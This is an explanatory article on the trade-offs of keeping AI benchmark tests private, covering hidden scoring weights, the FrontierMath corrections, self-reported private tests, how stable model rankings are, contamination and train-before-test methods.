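Economic theory offers a reason to hide the weights anyway. Truong and colleagues describe a model in which an employer announces it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's tasks. The worker then has to put effort into all of them, whereas a worker who knew the weights would be encouraged to neglect the less valuable ones. AI companies might respond to hidden weights in the same way, but they hardly did in the rule-based version of the simulation, where 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently.

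Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not check whether any real private test shifts them in this way. With a different set of opening tests, the clinical and legal gaps did not widen in the rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues therefore offer their results as hypotheses, and the ten out of 13 figure is not an estimate of how often secrecy works. The mechanism is plausible, but outsiders would struggle to detect it, because they would need to see the questions to discover that a medical test mostly rewards reasoning.

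### What outsiders cannot check

The clearest drawback of secrecy is that wrong answers in the test are harder to catch. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of its problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the problems.

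Anyone who suspected a fault in one of SWE-bench Verified's public tasks could examine the task, its tests and the official fix, and show the fault to others. With a private test, the organisers have to find the errors themselves or choose someone to look for them. Publishing a test does not guarantee that someone will find its errors, however, as SWE-bench Verified also shows.

A small public sample can reveal a high error rate if the organisers draw it at random. If 42% of a test's problems contain errors, a random sample of twelve would include about five faulty ones, and the chance of it including none would be about 0.1%. If the organisers instead pick the examples they consider clearest, the sample may have far fewer errors than the rest of the test.

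Readers also cannot tell whether a private test measures what it is said to measure. A supposed test of general intelligence might consist mainly of coding and factual recall. Truong and colleagues therefore propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test measures, how it does so, and evidence that its scores predict something useful. The organisers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, similarly keep live questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

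This would help more with relevance than with wrong answers, since a well-designed test can still contain bad questions. Independent reviewers who see the full test under a confidentiality agreement could check both. Each additional reviewer adds some risk of a leak, but the risk is small compared with that of sending every question to several AI companies.

Nobody can repeat the scoring of a private test without the organisers' help. The problem is greatest when a company writes the test, runs it and reports its own result, as OpenAI did with its internal coding test. Ganhotra gives two more examples from 2026. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and the software company Cursor reported scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench, when it announced a model.

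Readers of a private leaderboard have to trust the organisers, whose funding may give them a reason to favour someone. Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems did not know the details of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing that involvement publicly without OpenAI's permission, and Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have been more open. Readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge FrontierMath scores, though it does not show that any score is wrong.

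Truong and colleagues also warn about organisers that sell services to the companies they rank. A neutral organiser reduces this problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps its face-recognition test data secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but it does not evaluate products of its own and it publishes detailed reports.

### What a ranking can show when the scores mislead

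Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet, and progress continued. Hardt argues that this was possible because models' rankings often carry over to new data even when their scores do not.

The best evidence comes from image classification. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* reports that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt describes a harder test called ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

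FrontierMath fits this pattern too. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. When an official answer is wrong, every good model usually loses a point, so the error lowers the scores more than it changes the order. The faulty version could still have given a reasonable indication of which of two models was better at mathematics, but it would have understated the share of the problems a model could solve.

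Contamination is a greater threat to rankings because it can affect models unequally. If two models would score 70% and 68% without it, and memorised answers add one point to the first and six to the second, the weaker model moves ahead. The ImageNet models in these comparisons all trained on the same data, but companies now choose their own training data and seldom disclose all of it. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has prepared better than a stronger one.

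Combining many tasks into one ranking makes the order even less stable. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position across tasks. Model A beats model B on one task and loses to it on another, so they tie. A weak third model then joins, finishing between A and B on the first task and last on the second. A's average position is now 1.5 and B's is 2, so A leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

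*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a 2026 paper listed by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that language-model tests rank models differently even when they are meant to measure similar skills. The paper proposes, as Hardt also does, training every model on the same examples of a task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared. However, companies do not always let outsiders train their models further. The method also measures how well a model performs after extra training, whereas most customers use the model as it comes.
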